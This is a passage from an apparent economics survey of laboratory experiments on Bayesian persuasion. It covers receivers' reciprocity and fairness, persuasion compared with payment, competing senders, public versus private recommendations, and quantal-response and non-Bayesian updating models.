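Ties are a better place to look for punishment, because punishing the sender there costs the receiver nothing. Lu estimates that receivers guessed red at about 60 per cent of ties in Nguyen's five-card game. As many as 40 per cent of guesses at ties could have been punishments if receivers without a grudge always guessed red, but there is no sign of punishment if they tossed a coin. Either way, most guesses at a tie rewarded a sender whose signal had given the receiver nothing.

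Some receivers in the urn experiment were also gullible, guessing red at posteriors below one half. They gave up their own money in a way that benefited the sender, which a desire to punish cannot explain. Reciprocity may well add to the number of refusals, but a gradual response to the posterior is not evidence for it, since Tang and Ho found a gradual response in a task without a sender.

A more direct test is to replace the human sender with a computer, so that receivers have no sender's intentions to resent. *Persuading an audience* (Ziegler 2023) came close to this. In its game, two receivers each decide whether to invest without knowing whether the state is good or bad, and the sender wants them to invest in either state. In the first experiment, a computer sent the recommendations, and receivers knew nothing about any sender's intentions. In the second, other participants acted as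 senders. They chose among the same signals and earned money for every receiver who invested, and the receivers knew this.

Receivers followed the human senders only slightly less often than the computer. The drop was similar for all the signals, including the ones that left receivers with the least, where reciprocity predicts a larger drop. The receivers had good reason to resent the senders, since the median sender chose the signal that was best for himself. However, Ziegler's receivers also had to think about each other's choices, which may have drawn their attention away from the sender, and the two experiments had different participants. Even so, this is the best available evidence on the question, and it favours error over reciprocity as the explanation.

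One of Ziegler's findings suggests that receivers care how they are treated. Sometimes the computer recommended investing to one receiver in the bad state and told the other to stay out. The receiver who got the bad advice invested less afterwards. When both got the same bad advice, neither invested less. Ziegler thinks that receivers dislike unequal treatment, which would mean they dislike it even when a computer is responsible.

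An experiment can separate random error from reciprocity without using a computer. Receivers who make random errors respond only to the posterior, while receivers who reciprocate also respond to the rest of the signal. Suppose two signals in the urn game each have a red message that leaves a 60 per cent chance of red. Under the first signal, the blue message proves that the ball is blue, and the receiver's expected payoff is $1.56. Under the second, the blue message leaves a 30 per cent chance of red, and her expected payoff is $1.38. A receiver with θ = 1 would follow the red message from the first signal but not the second, whereas an error-prone receiver would be equally likely to follow either. A design like Au and Li's suits this test because the sender chooses both posteriors.

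### Unequal earnings

Fairness can also mean a dislike of unequal incomes, regardless of intentions. In Fehr and Schmidt's (1999) model, a person loses some satisfaction for each unit she earns less than another player, and usually a smaller amount for each unit she earns more. The model's prediction for persuasion depends on when the receiver compares incomes.

The sender-optimal signal in the urn game and Wu and Ye's Partial detector both give the two players equal or nearly equal expected earnings before the ball is drawn. A receiver who considers the whole round therefore has no reason to feel unfairly treated.

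If the receiver guesses red after Partial's red message, the sender gets 100 units for certain, while she gets 50 with probability 0.68. On average she earns 34 and ends up 66 behind. If she guesses blue, she earns 16 on average and is never behind. Leaving aside any discomfort at being ahead, she should guess blue if she would give up more than 18/66, or about 0.27, units of her own earnings to reduce her disadvantage by one unit. Receivers followed this message 86 per cent of the time, so either few of them were that envious or most did not compare earnings at that moment.

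### Paying for the same guess

A sender who wants a guess of red could also pay for it. The urn game shows how closely paying and persuading can match.

Suppose the sender provides no information but offers the receiver a bonus if she guesses red. Without the bonus, she expects $1.33 from guessing blue and 67 cents from guessing red, so a bonus of 67 cents makes her indifferent. If she then guesses red, the sender collects $2, pays her 67 cents, and keeps $1.33, the same amount he expects from the sender-optimal signal.

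The two methods match because each costs the sender $2 in a third of the rounds. A persuader loses his $2 prize in the one round in three when the message is blue. A payer wins every round, but he has to compensate the receiver for being wrong in four rounds out of six instead of two, and each extra mistake costs her $2.

This works only because the sender's prize equals what the receiver loses by wrongly guessing red. Paying is better for the sender if his prize is larger than that loss, and persuading is better if it is smaller. In the variant of the urn game with a persuasion threshold of 3/4, the sender's prize is $3 and a wrong guess of red still costs the receiver $2. The sender could buy the guess for $1.11 and keep $1.89, whereas persuasion earns him $1.33. An experimenter who wants to compare the two methods fairly has to consider the size of the prize relative to the loss.

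With equal stakes, the match also holds for more generous offers. The table shows four ways to give the receiver something in the original urn game, assuming she accepts.

| Receiver's gain over no information | Bonus for guessing red | Blue balls reported as red | Posterior after a red message | Sender's payoff by either method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.67 | 50% | 0.50 | $1.33 |
| $0.22 | $0.89 | 33% | 0.60 | $1.11 |
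| $0.33 | $1.00 | 25% | 0.67 | $1.00 |
| $0.67 | $1.33 | 0% | 1 | $0.67 |

Combining persuasion with payment also leaves the sender's expected earnings unchanged. If he sends the red message for three blue balls in four, the posterior after a red message is 0.4, and he needs to offer the receiver a 40-cent bonus for guessing red. He pays it only after a red message, which comes up five times in six, so he again expects $1.33.

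In other games, a sender can do better by combining persuasion and payment, and Luo (2025), in *Paying and Persuading*, derives conditions under which the sender strictly prefers to use both. When the same sender and receiver meet repeatedly, the sender should pay only after exhausting the incentives that information can provide. The urn game with equal stakes is a special case in which the sender is, in theory, indifferent between persuasion and payment, so any difference in the laboratory must come from how people behave.

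### Why persuaders did better than payers

*Incentives or Persuasion?* (Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov, 2019) compares persuasion with payment in an experiment where principals act as senders and agents as receivers. Principals did better when they persuaded than when they paid, and agents were more demanding when offered money than when offered information. Coricelli, Aristidou and Vostroknutov (2023) reissued the paper under the same title.

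Fréchette and colleagues report that senders' strategies were close to equilibrium on average, and that the task was remarkably simple because the design built in some features of equilibrium behaviour. This simplicity limits how far the result generalises. In the urn experiment, where senders set every probability themselves, many were commitment-blind and chose signals that would not persuade a Bayesian. Naming a price is hard to get wrong in that way, so persuasion may beat payment only when the task prevents such mistakes.

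Agents' higher demands need a separate explanation because they concern the other player. Risk aversion does not explain them, at least in the urn game. A receiver who takes the 67-cent bonus and guesses red ends up with either 67 cents or $2.67, while one who guesses blue ends up with either nothing or $2. The averages are equal, but a cautious person would usually prefer the option that never leaves her with nothing, so she should accept a smaller bonus rather than demand a larger one.

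Errors in updating could explain part of the difference, since gullible receivers settle for too little information, whereas receivers offered cash have no message to misread. But the urn experiment also had sceptical receivers, so this explanation works only if the gullible ones were more numerous or their errors had a larger effect.

Money is also easier to judge. A receiver offered 67 cents by someone who stands to win $2 can see at once that he is keeping two thirds. To work out how a signal divides the gains, she has to calculate how often it will mislead her and what that is worth to each player. She may therefore accept a poor split presented as a set of probabilities when she would reject the same split in money. The economists had bargaining in mind, since *Incentives or Persuasion?* cites the ultimatum experiment by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982).

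Reciprocity theory offers another explanation, which does not assume that receivers misunderstand anything. A sender who informs the receiver can give her at most full information, which is worth 67 cents to her. A payer can offer up to his whole $2 prize, which would bring her earnings to $2.67. The equitable payoff, halfway between the most and the least he could give her, therefore rises from $1.67 to $2.00, and any given offer looks less kind when it comes as cash. With θ = 1, as before, the receiver requires a bonus of $1.00. The payer keeps $1.00, less than the $1.15 the persuader earned from the same receiver.

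This account would reconcile the two experiments. Receivers could resent uninformative senders, as Au and Li argue, and still demand less from persuaders than from payers. Capping the bonus at $1.33 would test the account, because the most generous payment would then be worth as much to the receiver as full information. Reciprocity theory predicts that under the cap she will accept about 85 cents and the payer will keep $1.15, the same as the persuader. If she still demands more from payers, the more likely reason is that a poor offer is easier to recognise in cash.

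## Competing senders and several receivers

A receiver who hears from one sender can protect herself only by refusing to follow him. If a second sender wants her to make the opposite guess, she can also compare the two messages. Wu and Ye added such a sender to their one-sender game. Ziegler instead used more than one receiver, so each had to judge both the sender's message and what another receiver would do.

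### Two senders with opposite aims

Wu and Ye recruited 105 undergraduates for the two-sender treatment. The students played 30 paid rounds in groups of three that changed from round to round. The box again held three red balls and seven blue. The red sender earned 200 units if the receiver guessed red, the blue sender earned 100 if she guessed blue, and the receiver earned 70 for a correct guess.

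The red sender moved first and chose from the Full, Partial and None detectors of the one-sender game. The blue sender saw the red sender's detector and its message, and then chose his own detector. The red sender's Partial detector reported 20 per cent of blue balls as red, and the blue sender's reported 20 per cent of red balls as blue. Both were otherwise accurate. Neither sender saw the ball. The receiver saw both detectors and both messages before she guessed.

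Theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working out the last player's best choice and then moving back one player at a time. The receiver, who moves last, should guess the more likely colour. Her hardest case is a red message from the red sender's Partial followed by a blue message from the blue sender's Partial. The red message is five times as likely for a red ball as for a blue one, so it moves the odds on red from 3:7 to 15:7. The blue message is five times as likely for a blue ball, so it moves the odds back to 3:7. She should therefore guess blue, as she would without any messages.

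After a red message from Partial, the ball is red with a probability of 68 per cent. A blue sender who sees this message and stays silent earns nothing, because the receiver guesses red. If he chooses Full, he wins whenever the ball is blue, which is 32 per cent of the time. If he chooses Partial, he also wins when his detector misreports a red ball, which raises his chance to 45 per cent. He should therefore choose Partial too. After None he should choose None, because the receiver already leans towards blue.

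The table gives the red sender's expected payoff for each reply, if the receiver always guesses the likelier colour.

| Red sender's detector | Blue sender replies with None | Blue sender replies with Partial | Blue sender replies with Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Partial | 88 | 48 | 60 |
| None | 0 | 48 | 60 |

If the blue sender replies optimally, the red sender earns 60 units from Full, 48 from Partial and nothing from None, so he should reveal everything. A sender with no rival benefits from Partial because he wins some rounds in which the ball is blue. A rival who matches Partial wins all of those rounds, plus a fifth of the rounds in which the ball is red.

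The menu makes this penalty smaller than it would be if senders could choose any signal. A blue sender who could set his own probabilities would report just enough red balls as blue to leave the receiver at even odds. He would then win 64 per cent of the time after a noisy red message, and the red sender would earn only 32 units from Partial. With the menu, the red sender gives up 12 units (12 cents) a round by choosing Partial instead of Full.

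The prediction of full revelation also holds well beyond this game. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study senders with exactly opposed interests who can run independent experiments. With two states, every equilibrium fully reveals the state as long as at least one sender cares what the receiver believes. The result depends on opposed interests. Wu and Ye cite theoretical examples by Li and Norman in which an additional sender leads to less information.

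### What a rival changed

Wu and Ye measure informativeness as the chance that a receiver who uses the information well guesses correctly. Competition raised it from 87.9 per cent with one sender to 95.6 per cent with two, a little over half of the predicted rise from 86 to 100 per cent. The share of guesses that were actually correct rose from 86 to 93 per cent.

Wu and Ye attribute 73 per cent of the gain to the blue sender's information and the other 27 per cent to the change in the red sender's behaviour. A receiver who saw only the red sender's message could have guessed correctly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent in the one-sender game.

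| Detector | One sender, all rounds | Red sender with a rival, all rounds | One sender, last ten rounds | Red sender with a rival, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 25% | 34% | 26% | 39% |
| Partial | 66% | 48% | 70% | 49% |
| None | 9% | 17% | 4% | 12% |

Partial was chosen much less often but remained the most common choice. The drop is statistically significant, but the rise in the use of Full is not (p = 0.14 over all rounds). That test compares only 14 session averages, so it could easily miss a real change. In the version published in 2023, Wu and Ye list the more frequent use of Full among their findings.

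The evidence for that finding comes from the smaller sample, which excludes senders who kept choosing None. There, Full rises from 22 to 41 per cent, and the red sender's behaviour accounts for half the gain in information. But senders chose None more often when they had a rival, so the exclusion probably removed more people from that treatment. Those who remained may have understood the game better than the senders without a rival.

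Blue senders mostly replied as predicted to a noisy red message, choosing Partial 56 per cent of the time, Full 31 per cent and None 14 per cent. They were slower to learn to stay silent after None, staying silent in only a third of cases overall but in about half during the last ten rounds.

Receivers did well with two sources, except when both were noisy and disagreed. In that case, they correctly guessed blue 77 per cent of the time overall, but only 69 per cent in the last ten rounds. Those who guessed red may have given too much weight to the red message, or too little to the fact that most of the balls were blue.

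### Why the noisy detector paid as well as the truth

Red senders earned about the same from Partial as from Full because of the other players' choices. If receivers had always guessed the likelier colour, but blue senders had replied as they actually did, Partial would have earned about 57 units instead of 48. Most of the increase comes from the blue senders who stayed silent, because an unanswered red message usually wins. Receivers' mistakes add a little over three units, mainly because some of them guessed red when the messages conflicted. This brings Partial to about 61 units, compared with 60 for Full.

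Blue senders who failed to match Partial also lost little by it. After a noisy red message, matching should have earned them 45 units on average, against 32 for Full. It actually earned about 35, because receivers did not always side with the blue sender when the messages conflicted. At the receivers' error rate in the last ten rounds, matching earned slightly less than Full. The receivers' errors with conflicting messages thus weakened the blue sender's incentive to match, which in turn weakened the red sender's incentive to tell the whole truth.

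A red sender who chose None could expect about 45 units, rather than the zero that theory predicts, because blue senders often revealed something when they would have done better to stay silent. Confused red senders therefore got only weak feedback to correct them.

Fréchette and colleagues found that receivers who err by responding gradually to evidence make it worthwhile for a lone sender to be more truthful than the theory predicts. In Wu and Ye's game, errors by the players who move later have the opposite effect, making it worthwhile for the red sender to be less truthful. Wu and Ye model this with a quantal response equilibrium, in which the noisy detector becomes the red sender's best choice.

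Wu and Ye suggest two variants for future experiments. In one, the blue sender sees the red sender's detector but not its message. In the other, the two senders choose at the same time. Theory predicts full revelation in both. In the simultaneous game, the blue sender's Partial is never worse for him than Full, whatever the red sender does, so red senders do not have to forecast a reply. The game would test whether they reveal more as a result.

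### Rivals who can misreport or stay silent

Wu and Ye's senders could not misreport what a detector found, so a second sender could only add information. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, let senders misreport at a cost. In one treatment, a single sender who knew the state advised a decision maker. In the other, two equally informed senders with conflicting interests each advised her privately. The second sender did not increase the information she obtained, and she obtained less than in the most informative equilibrium. The senders were worse off because they spent more on misreporting than they gained from persuasion, and total welfare fell.

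Other experiments that Wu and Ye review also give mixed results. Sheth (2019) studied senders who could withhold information but not lie, as under the verifiable rule in the urn game. Competition led senders to disclose more, and receivers earned more, although receivers' inferences from silence changed little. Battaglini and colleagues (2019) compared a legislature advised by one committee with one advised by several. The additional committees did not provide significantly more information, and Battaglini and colleagues suggest that more advice may have confused the legislature.

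These results suggest that competition helps a receiver most when every message contains facts that nobody can falsify. She then benefits even if the senders choose badly and she is no better at interpreting their messages. When senders can lie, a rival's message may only give her another claim to doubt. But the experiments differ in what the senders know and when they move, so the ability to lie may not be the only cause of the difference in results.

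### Two receivers whose choices affect each other

In Ziegler's game, a sender wants two receivers to invest whether the state is good or bad, and the two states are equally likely. A receiver who stays out earns 170 points. The table shows how much more or less she earns by investing.

| Game | Good state, other invests | Good state, other stays out | Bad state, other invests | Bad state, other stays out |
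|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | +40 | +10 | −70 | −100 |
| Substitutes | +40 | +90 | −150 | −100 |

In the first game the receivers' investments are strategic complements, meaning that a receiver earns more from investing when the other invests too, as when two firms benefit from a shared technology. In the second they are strategic substitutes, so a receiver earns less from investing when the other also invests, as when two firms would compete for the same customers. Without information, investing loses between 5 and 55 points on average in either game, so a receiver should not invest.

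In the good state, the sender always recommends investing to both receivers. In the bad state, he recommends it only some of the time, just as the prosecutor in the first section incriminates only some innocent defendants. He also has to decide whether to give both receivers the same recommendation.

With public messages, both receivers get the same recommendation and know it. With the private messages in this experiment, neither receiver sees the other's message, and when the state is bad, at most one of them gets a recommendation to invest. The messages have to stay private because receivers who learned that their recommendations differed would know that the state was bad, and neither would invest.

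Each receiver must want to follow her recommendation when she expects the other receiver to follow his. Theorists call this the obedience condition. It does the same work here as the persuasion threshold does with a single receiver. Let r be the probability that a given receiver gets a recommendation to invest in the bad state, and L her loss if she follows it. In the good state both receivers invest and she gains 40 points. Since the states are equally likely, following pays if

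40 ≥ rL, or r ≤ 40/L.

With public messages, receivers who invest in the bad state do so together, so L is 70 under complements and 150 under substitutes. With private messages, each does so alone, so L is 100 in both games. The last column of the table below gives the share of cases in which each receiver invests if she always follows Ziegler's signal.

| Game | Messages | Highest r that satisfies obedience | r in Ziegler's "optimal" signal | Predicted investment |
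|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | Public | 57% | 48% | 74% |
| Complements | Private | 40% | 34% | 67% |
| Substitutes | Public | 27% | 23% | 62% |
| Substitutes | Private | 40% | 34% | 67% |

When investments are complements, a receiver loses less on a bad investment if others invest too. The sender should therefore use public messages, which let him recommend bad investments more often. When investments are substitutes, a receiver loses more if others also make the bad investment, so the sender should use private messages and mislead at most one receiver.

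Obedience is more fragile under complements. If a receiver doubts that the other will follow the recommendation, investing becomes less attractive. There is also a second equilibrium in which neither ever invests. With the optimal public signal, a receiver gains from investing only if she is at least 86 per cent sure that the other will follow. With Ziegler's more cautious public signal, which recommends investing in the bad state 19 per cent of the time, she needs to be only about 25 per cent sure. Under substitutes, doubts about the other receiver make investing more attractive.

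The obedience condition extends an older idea, correlated equilibrium, in which a third party recommends actions to players who know the payoffs but not each other's recommendations. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested correlated equilibrium with Chicken, a game in which each player wants to stand firm if the other gives way. Players received private recommendations drawn from a publicly announced distribution, and these changed how they played. Ziegler's sender can use recommendations both to coordinate the receivers and to give them some information about an unknown state.

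### How receivers responded to public and private messages

All 432 participants in Ziegler's first experiment, recruited from university subject pools in Amsterdam and Munich, were receivers, and a computer was the sender. Each participant played only one of the two games and saw one of the two kinds of message. Participants faced three signals for 20 rounds each: a cautious one, the optimal one, and an aggressive one that violates the obedience condition. Ziegler paid them for two randomly chosen rounds, at five cents a point.

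In each round, the software showed receivers the payoffs, the signal and their own recommendation. Receivers followed between 78 and 90 per cent of recommendations when the signal satisfied the obedience condition and 66 per cent when it did not. These rates include recommendations to stay out, which are easy to follow because a receiver gets them only in the bad state. Investment is a stricter measure of persuasion. In the game with complements, receivers invested 44 per cent of the time under the two signals that satisfied the obedience condition, compared with a predicted 64 per cent.

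The obedience condition predicts the direction of the responses better than their size. Risk-neutral receivers should have followed the cautious and optimal signals equally often, but receivers followed the optimal one 13 percentage points less often. Risk aversion can explain part of this difference, since the optimal signal leaves them an expected gain of less than five points. The aggressive signal should have ended investment under complements, yet some receivers still trusted it.

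Under complements, public messages raised investment by 9 percentage points over private ones, when theory predicted 3. Under substitutes, theory predicted that public messages would lower investment by 4 points. They lowered it by only 1, which is not significantly different from zero, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the predicted 4-point drop. Pooling the two games gives firmer evidence. At the optimal signal, where the experiment had the most power, the effect of public over private messages exceeded the prediction by 6 points (p = 0.024).

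The clearest departure from the predictions is that receivers trusted public recommendations more than private ones. Ziegler made the payoffs from following public and private recommendations nearly equal, so receivers should have followed both equally often. With the two signals that satisfy obedience, they followed public recommendations 5 percentage points more often (p = 0.004). When the receivers' actions were substitutes, this difference cancelled the advantage private messages had from recommending investment more often.

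Receivers also expected each other to follow public messages more. Their choices were close to optimal given their beliefs about the state and the other receiver. The advantage of public messages disappeared when Ziegler turned the same decisions into lotteries with no second receiver, so a difference in risk does not explain it.

Ziegler offers two explanations. Private messages are harder to reason about, because a receiver has to work out what the other may have heard. With public messages, participants made fewer mistakes in the comprehension quizzes and their choices varied less. Erratic behaviour by one receiver also makes following the message less attractive to the other, at least when the receivers' actions are complements.

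The other explanation is that receivers dislike unequal treatment, as described in the previous section. When only one receiver got bad advice in the first round with a new signal, that receiver invested about 12 points less in later rounds. By Ziegler's rough calculation, complexity accounts for about 61 per cent of the public messages' unexpected advantage and the dislike of unequal treatment for the rest.

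These explanations are more tentative than the main result. For *Optimal (mis)coordination under uncertainty*, Ziegler (2021) preregistered investment and following as the main outcomes, but he devised the analysis of the two explanations after seeing the data. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, provide independent support for the second explanation. They tested six versions of a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Following the recommendations gave both players the same expected payoff but left one ahead after the round, and this inequality made the recommendations less effective.

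### How senders chose between the channels

In Ziegler's second experiment, 120 participants acted as senders and 240 as receivers. Each sender earned 90 points a round, plus 100 for each receiver who invested. Senders chose among the six signals from the first experiment, three public and three private, and could see how receivers in their group had responded to each signal used so far.

Senders used public messages in 55 per cent of rounds. They used them 22 percentage points more often when the receivers' choices were complements than when they were substitutes, as theory predicts. This could reflect strategic reasoning or learning from the figures on the screen. Either way, senders adjusted to how the receivers' choices affected each other, a subtler feature of the game than a single receiver's persuasion threshold.

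Senders were worse at deciding how aggressive a signal to send. Under substitutes, they chose the aggressive signal most often, although a receiver who followed it would lose money on average. Under complements, they chose the three signals about equally often. In both cases, their choices were more aggressive than the best response to the receivers' stated beliefs. Over the 21 rounds, senders chose the optimal signal less often and the cautious one more often, but they kept using the aggressive one.

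The senders' beliefs help explain why. They expected the share of receivers who followed a recommendation to invest to be only 6 percentage points lower with the aggressive signal than with the cautious one, while receivers expected a drop of 17 points. Senders who think receivers hardly notice how often they are misled have little reason to choose the cautious signal.

### Larger groups and shared interests

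Two receivers are a small audience, but an experiment with a realistic crowd is expensive. *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022) instead recommended one of three routes to one person at a time and had a computer play the other travellers. This design can represent heavy traffic, where private recommendations are useful because they spread drivers out. But it leaves out the doubts about other people that made private messages less persuasive in Ziegler's experiment.

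A sender may also want what is best for the receivers as a group. Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the ‘Greater Good’*, designed a policy for such a sender when people are uncertain how much they would personally gain from each action. The policy gives people a recommendation that reveals only part of the information, so that they choose what serves the group more often than they would if they knew everything. In theory, it works even if people are averse to risk, make common errors in updating their beliefs, or care about others. In an online experiment with 2,600 participants, it did no better than telling people everything.

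## Models of the departures from the Bayesian benchmark

Real receivers follow persuasive messages often but not always, and many senders don't choose the signal that would earn them the most. Economists have several models of these departures. In one, people make random errors, but fewer when errors would reduce their earnings more. In another, receivers revise their beliefs by a consistent rule that differs from Bayes' rule. In a third, receivers hold correct beliefs but have different personal thresholds for how much proof they require. The fourth, commitment blindness, applies to senders. All four can produce similar averages, so an experimenter needs more than averages to choose between them.

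### Errors that depend on their cost

In quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players make random errors of this kind and take into account that the others do too.

In the usual version, called logit, a receiver who has seen a message guesses red with probability

P(red) = e^(λU(red)) / (e^(λU(red)) + e^(λU(blue))).

U(red) and U(blue) are the receiver's expected payoffs from the two guesses, and λ measures her precision. At λ = 0 she makes each guess with probability one half. As λ grows, she becomes more likely to make the guess with the higher expected payoff. Only the difference between the payoffs matters, so she makes a mistake less often when it would lower her expected payoff by more.

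In the urn game with one red ball and two blue, a correct guess pays $2. If the receiver's posterior probability of red is p, guessing red is worth 4p − 2 dollars more than guessing blue. Fréchette and colleagues estimated λ at 1.68 for receivers under full commitment and the unverifiable rule. When p is 2/3, guessing red is worth 67 cents more, and a receiver with this λ guesses red 75 per cent of the time. Even when she is certain of the colour, she guesses wrong 3 per cent of the time.

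(The formula in their article gives a correct guess a payoff of 1. With that payoff, their receivers under the verifiable rule would reach a correlation of only 0.54 even if senders told the whole truth, and the fitted model reaches 0.64. The estimates make sense only with payoffs in dollars.)

The table shows what a sender can expect from this receiver if he always sends the red message for a red ball.

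| Blue balls reported truthfully | Posterior after a red message | She guesses red after it | Overall chance of a red guess | Sender's payoff | Payoff against a Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 25% | 0.25 | $0.49 | $0 |
| half | 0.50 | 50% | 0.34 | $0.69 | $1.33 |
| three quarters | 0.67 | 75% | 0.39 | $0.79 | $1.00 |
| all | 1 | 97% | 0.34 | $0.69 | $0.67 |

With a logit receiver, the textbook optimum earns the sender exactly as much as full disclosure at every finite precision λ. A red message at the textbook optimum leaves the receiver indifferent, so she follows it only half the time, however precise she is. At the estimated λ, the sender does best by reporting 79 per cent of blue balls truthfully, which gives a posterior of 0.70 after a red message.

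Fréchette and colleagues estimated the sender's best reply at about 63 per cent, using a more flexible model that allowed for differences between receivers and between messages. That choice costs the sender only four cents a round against the logit receiver.

### What the estimates took from the data

The same formula describes senders, with their own precision λS. Signals that earn more against error-prone receivers get a higher probability. But the formula needs a list of signals, and a sender with sliders chooses from a continuum. Fréchette and colleagues note in an earlier version of their article that researchers usually lay a grid over the possible choices, which is impractical here. Three messages and steps of ten percentage points would already give 4,356 signals.

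For each rule, they instead sorted the signals that senders had chosen into four groups, using the clustering algorithm they had used to identify commitment blindness, and represented each group by its typical signal. They then estimated the receivers' precision separately from the senders', because a receiver who sees both the signal and the message doesn't have to guess anything about the sender. For senders, they took the average expected payoff of the signals in each group and found the λS that made the observed choices most likely. Finally, they simulated 10,000 rounds.

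| Rule, full commitment | λ of senders | λ of receivers | φB, model | φB, observed | φ, model | φ, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | 0.21 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Unverifiable | 0.41 | 1.68 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The observed gap between the rules is 0.43 in φB, the information sent, and 0.46 in φ, the information received. The model produces gaps of 0.31 and 0.38, which is the basis for the claim that it explains 70 to 80 per cent of the gap.

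The senders' precision is so low (λS = 0.41) that a signal earning a dollar more per round than another would be only one and a half times as likely to be chosen. The typical signals' earnings probably differ by less than that, so the simulated senders pick almost at random among the four. The model therefore reproduces the gap mainly because the typical signals already differ between the rules. It includes a commitment-blind signal because some senders chose one, but it doesn't explain why anyone would.

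Wu and Ye's senders had three detectors, so no clustering was necessary. Wu and Ye gave the model a harder test by fitting a single λ to everyone. They chose the λ that minimised the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual choices. With payoffs in dollars, λ was 8.9 in the first ten rounds of the one-sender game and 10.9 in the last ten.

| One-sender game, all rounds | Predicted | Observed |
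|---|---|---|
| Sender chooses Full | 29% | 25% |
| Sender chooses Partial | 67% | 66% |
| Sender chooses None | 4% | 9% |
| Receiver guesses red after Partial's red message | 86% | 86% |
| Receiver guesses blue after None | 89% | 88% |

A model with one parameter fits all of these results closely. Its largest error in the last ten rounds is for receivers who got no information, of whom 80 per cent guessed blue against a predicted 90, but senders hardly ever chose None by then. The model's average squared error was 0.28, compared with about 0.58 for a model of purely random choice.

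With two competing senders, λ was much lower, rising from 3.8 to 4.3, and the model fit less well. It correctly predicts that the blue sender's most common response to a noisy red message is his own noisy detector, but it predicts this response 40 per cent of the time, and the observed figure was 56 per cent. For the red sender, Wu and Ye report predictions of 46 per cent Full, 54 per cent Partial and no use of None, but red senders chose None 17 per cent of the time.

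Wu and Ye's predictions for the red sender look like a mistake. At λ = 4.2, the formula reproduces their figures for the blue sender and the receiver, but for the red sender it gives about 37 per cent Full, 38 per cent Partial and 25 per cent None. Errors by the later players make None worth about 55 cents to him, against 64 cents for either of the others, and this gap is small enough that an error-prone sender should still choose None fairly often. With these figures, the model overpredicts None and no longer explains why Partial was clearly the most common choice.

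Wu and Ye interpret the rise in λ over time as learning, which is plausible. The differences across experiments are harder to reconcile with the model. Per dollar, the receivers' precision ranges from 1.3 in the urn game to 10.9 in Wu and Ye's, a factor of more than eight. If receivers in the urn game had been as precise per dollar as Wu and Ye's, they would almost never have ignored a posterior of 0.68, because their prize was four times as large. Measured relative to the prize for a correct guess, the estimates differ only by a factor of about two, so receivers seem to respond more to the odds than to the size of the prize.

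### Updating by the wrong rule

A receiver may also err systematically, in a way that no increase in care would remove. The most common model of this, from David Grether (1980), puts an exponent on each part of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^a × (prior odds)^b.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the message in the high state divided by its probability in the low state. A Bayesian has a = b = 1. If a is below 1, she responds too little to evidence, and if b is below 1, she gives the prior too little weight.

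In the urn game the prior odds on red are 1/2. If the sender sends the red message for every red ball and for a share y of blue balls, the message's likelihood ratio is 1/y. The receiver guesses red if her posterior odds on red are at least 1, so y can be at most (1/2)^(b/a). The table shows this limit for four receivers and what both players earn when y equals it.

| Weight on evidence, a | Weight on prior, b | Blue balls he can report as red | Bayesian posterior after a red message | Sender earns | Receiver earns |
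|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | $1.33 | $1.33 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 25% | 0.67 | $1.00 | $1.67 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 71% | 0.41 | $1.61 | $1.06 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% | 0.50 | $1.33 | $1.33 |

The point at which a receiver switches from blue to red depends only on the ratio b/a. A receiver who underuses the evidence and the prior equally therefore switches at the same point as a Bayesian, although her beliefs are too close to even. A receiver who underuses the evidence relative to the prior earns more than a Bayesian, because the sender has to give her more information before she will switch.

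Geng and Guan estimated a lower weight on the prior than on the evidence, which in the urn game would make receivers easier to persuade than Bayesians. With weights of b = 0.4 on the prior and a = 0.7 on the evidence, the sender could report two thirds of blue balls as red. But to earn the most from Fréchette and colleagues' receivers, the sender would have had to report only about 37 per cent of blue balls as red. The biased updating that experimenters have measured therefore moves the sender's best signal in the wrong direction, and something else, such as error, must more than cancel its effect.

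### Which biases leave the theory usable

The standard way to find the sender's best signal is to plot his payoff against the receiver's Bayesian posterior. In the urn game, the payoff is $0 for posteriors below 1/2 and $2 otherwise. A signal gives the sender a weighted average of payoffs on this graph, and the same weights must average the posteriors to the prior. At the prior of 1/3, the highest average he can get is $1.33, which lies on the straight line from $0 at a posterior of 0 to $2 at a posterior of 1/2. Economists call the boundary that such lines trace above a graph its concavification.

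De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study which mistaken receivers this method still works for. The method requires only that the receiver's belief be a fixed function of the belief a Bayesian with the same prior would hold. The sender can then redraw the graph, plotting each payoff at the Bayesian posterior that triggers it. For the receiver with a = 1/2 in the table, the jump to $2 moves from 1/2 to 2/3, and the line now passes through $1.00 at the prior.

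De Clippel and Zhang proved that a rule has this property exactly when the receiver's belief after a message depends only on how likely that message is in each state relative to the other states. Her belief must therefore stay the same if the message is renamed, if its probability is halved in every state, or if the other messages change. Grether's rule meets this condition, as do Bayesian updating from the wrong prior and conservative updating, where the receiver moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. Rules that distort small and large probabilities the way people do when they choose between gambles can also meet it.

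Under correlation neglect, the habit of treating repeated evidence as independent, the Bayesian posterior no longer determines the receiver's belief, so the graph no longer determines the sender's payoff. Suppose the sender sends several copies of the same message and the receiver counts each one as fresh evidence, though a Bayesian would learn nothing from the extra copies. With two copies the sender can report 71 per cent of blue balls as red and still persuade the receiver, and with ten copies he can report 93 per cent. With enough copies he can come close to winning every round.

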